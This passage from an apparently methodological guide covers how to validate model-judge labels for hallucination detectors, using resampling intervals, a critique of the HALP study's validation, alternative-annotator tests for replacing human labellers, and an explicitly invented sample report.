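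Resampling can account for this if it draws whole answers or whole questions. Valjakka and colleagues resampled whole questions to get an interval for the agreement between their two annotators. They had 300 answers, one from each of three models to each of 100 questions, and kept each question's three answers together. The interval for κ was 0.729 to 0.879. A rough formula that treats the 300 answers as independent gives about 0.74 to 0.87, so the dependence made little difference here. It could matter much more for a long answer with dozens of claims.

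The intervals for single datasets are wider, at 0.642 to 0.968 for HotpotQA and 0.544 to 0.816 for TruthfulQA. The annotators may have found TruthfulQA harder, but about 33 questions per dataset are too few to tell.

A detector's AUROC needs the same treatment. If a test set has several claims per answer and several answers per question, it is safest to draw whole questions, so that all the answers to a question and their claims stay together.

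### HALP's validation as an example

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes anything, whether its answer to a question about an image will contain a hallucination. Eight models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Gemma-3-12B. To validate the labels, three experts independently labelled a stratified sample of 200 examples. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.89, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97% of the sample.

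This is a better check than many papers report. The experts evidently applied the rule consistently, and GPT-4 seldom disagreed with them. If 97% means 194 of 200, the Wilson interval is 94% to 99%. Kogilathota and colleagues also publish the judge's prompt and give results for each model.

What they leave out is how the errors divide between the classes. Across the eight models, GPT-4 labelled only about one answer in ten as hallucinated, so a judge that never flagged anything would have matched roughly 90% of such labels. Suppose the sample had 20 hallucinated answers and 180 correct ones. The six errors could then mean quite different things:

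| | All six are misses | All six are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 3% |
| "Hallucinated" labels that are right | 100% | 77% |
| κ with the experts | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Highest expected AUROC | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The last row gives the score a perfect detector would be expected to get if the label errors are unrelated to its scores. If all the errors were false alarms, that score would be below the 0.93 that HALP reports, and the probe would probably be reproducing some of GPT-4's mistakes. If they were all misses, 0.93 would not exceed the expected score. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth, although the experts' labels would show this for the sample. Readers also can't tell what the sample was stratified by. If it contained more hallucinations than the full set, the 97% would need reweighting.

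The sample is too small to compare the models. Split evenly, it would have 25 answers from each model, with two or three hallucinations among them. The models' hallucination rates differ widely under GPT-4's labels. On questions about relationships between objects, for instance, GPT-4 labeled 0.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers as hallucinations and 15.3% of LLaVA-Next-8B's. Part of this gap could come from GPT-4 if it treats the models' answers differently.

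GPT-4 was also instructed to flag objects that don't exist, but it received only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the image. If the reference answer is just "yes" and a model answers "Yes, beside the red car", GPT-4 can't check whether the car exists. About two-thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compare with a reference, so the 97% may not apply to the 20% that call for open-ended answers. It is unclear from the description of the validation whether the experts saw the images. If they didn't, they could have missed invented objects too.

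HALP's results therefore show that the probes predict GPT-4's labels well. To claim that the probes predict false descriptions of images, Kogilathota and colleagues would need experts to check those labels against the images and count the errors separately for each class.

### When a model may replace a human labeller

A κ of 0.7 or an agreement of 90% doesn't tell a benchmark builder whether a judge is good enough, because people disagree with each other too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

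1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare how well the model and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly above the annotator's share minus a margin ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
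4. Repeat this for every annotator, and adjust for having run several tests.
5. Accept the model if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so they are most lenient toward the model when human labels cost the most. The choice of ε can decide whether the model passes. Suppose that, on 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 8, the annotator it is compared with does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 88% and the annotator's is 92%. The model passes with ε at 0.2 (p = 0.0003) but fails with ε at 0.1 (p = 0.09).

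A pass therefore means that the model is an acceptable substitute at the chosen ε, though it may still label less accurately than the annotators it would replace. A report of the test should include ε and the reason for choosing it.

Rare hallucinations cause a more serious problem. Suppose three annotators correctly label 100 answers, five of which are hallucinated. A model that calls every answer correct does as well as each annotator on 95 answers, and each annotator does as well as the model on all 100. The gap is only five points, so the model passes the test even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for imbalanced labels, and anyone working with rare hallucinations should use it or a similar one.

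The basic test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if α for the mixed labels is reliably no more than a set margin below α for the human labels. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − α). If the annotators' α is 0.8, the model may lower it by at most 0.02.

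Because α corrects for chance, this version rejects the model that labels everything correct. The three annotators have an α of 1, so any drop in α leads to rejection, and replacing one of them with the model lowers it to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tried the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The count rose to 95 when they used each model's best prompting method on each dataset, though picking a method after seeing the results makes success more likely. Only one dataset, made up of small images, had independent correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

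Models that passed the test with 300 items often also passed with about 100. In simulations, tasks with two classes or few labels per item needed more items, and hallucination benchmarks often have both features. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when the annotators' own α is below 0.2. The margin grows as human annotators disagree more, and in their simulations a model that labelled at random began to pass when α fell below 0.1.

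Neither study is mainly about hallucination, so their results may not apply to it. One closely related dataset is SummEval, where experts rate summaries on four qualities, including consistency, which is whether a summary's facts match its source. Calderon and colleagues found that most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency.

Both tests also treat agreement with the annotators as the goal. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test for class labels always reproduces the majority vote. If most annotators miss an error, a judge that catches it loses credit. Cecil and Freedman's first annotators each missed about four-fifths of the errors that later reviewers confirmed, so a judge that found those errors could fail while one that missed them passed. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that bias shared by people and models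 limits every test based on human labels.

HALP's three experts and 200 examples would have been enough to run either test. The two annotators in Valjakka and colleagues' study would not.

### A sample report

The following report covers an invented probe tested on short factual answers. Its intervals come from resampling whole questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 questions, one answer each from models A and B |
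| Target criterion | factual correctness on 1 September 2026; one false specific claim makes an answer hallucinated |
| Prompt and guidelines | full text in the appendix, with eight worked examples |
| Graders | G, a model judge (version of 1 September 2026); H, a judge from another company (version of 20 August 2026) |
| Evidence access | reference answer, and up to three web searches per answer for each grader |
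| Class mapping | "undecided" and refusals count as correct; counting "undecided" as hallucinated changes the AUROC under G from 0.86 to 0.84 |
| Exclusions | 8 questions (16 answers) on which a grader returned an unreadable label |
| Human sample | 300 random questions (600 answers); two people searched for evidence without seeing G's labels, H's labels or the probe's scores |
| Agreement between people | 558 of 600 (93%), κ = 0.81, before a third person settled the other 42 |
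| Agreement of G with people | 546 of 600 (91%), κ = 0.77 |
| G's errors | 18 of 150 hallucinated answers missed; 36 of 450 correct answers flagged |
| G's recall | 88% (81% to 93%) |
| G's false-positive rate | 8% (6% to 11%) |
| G's errors on model A | 7 of 60 missed; 12 of 240 flagged (5%) |
| G's errors on model B | 11 of 90 missed; 24 of 210 flagged (11%) |
| Probe's AUROC, all answers | 0.86 under G (0.84 to 0.88); 0.81 under H (0.79 to 0.83) |
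| Probe's AUROC, human sample | 0.80 under human labels (0.75 to 0.85); 0.86 under G |
| Answer length alone, human sample | 0.61 under human labels |
| Training labels | G's, on a separate set of questions |

The probe scores six points higher under G's labels than under human labels on the same 600 answers. Random errors by G would have lowered the score, so the probe seems to have learned some of G's mistakes from its training labels. G's false-positive rate is also about twice as high on model B as on model A, so its labels shouldn't be used to compare the two models without a correction.

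The wording of the main claim depends on how much of this evidence the researchers have:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| G's labels only | "The probe agrees with labels from grader G (AUROC 0.86)." |
| Labels from G and H | "The probe agrees with labels from graders G and H (AUROC 0.86 and 0.81)." |
| Human labels checked against outside evidence | "The probe detects false claims in short answers from models A and B (AUROC 0.80, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.85, scored on whole answers)." |

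If the two people had compared each answer only with the stored reference, the last claim would have to be "detects answers that people judge inconsistent with the reference". The table does not support the unqualified claim "detects hallucinations", because the researchers tested only two models and did not test long answers or summaries.
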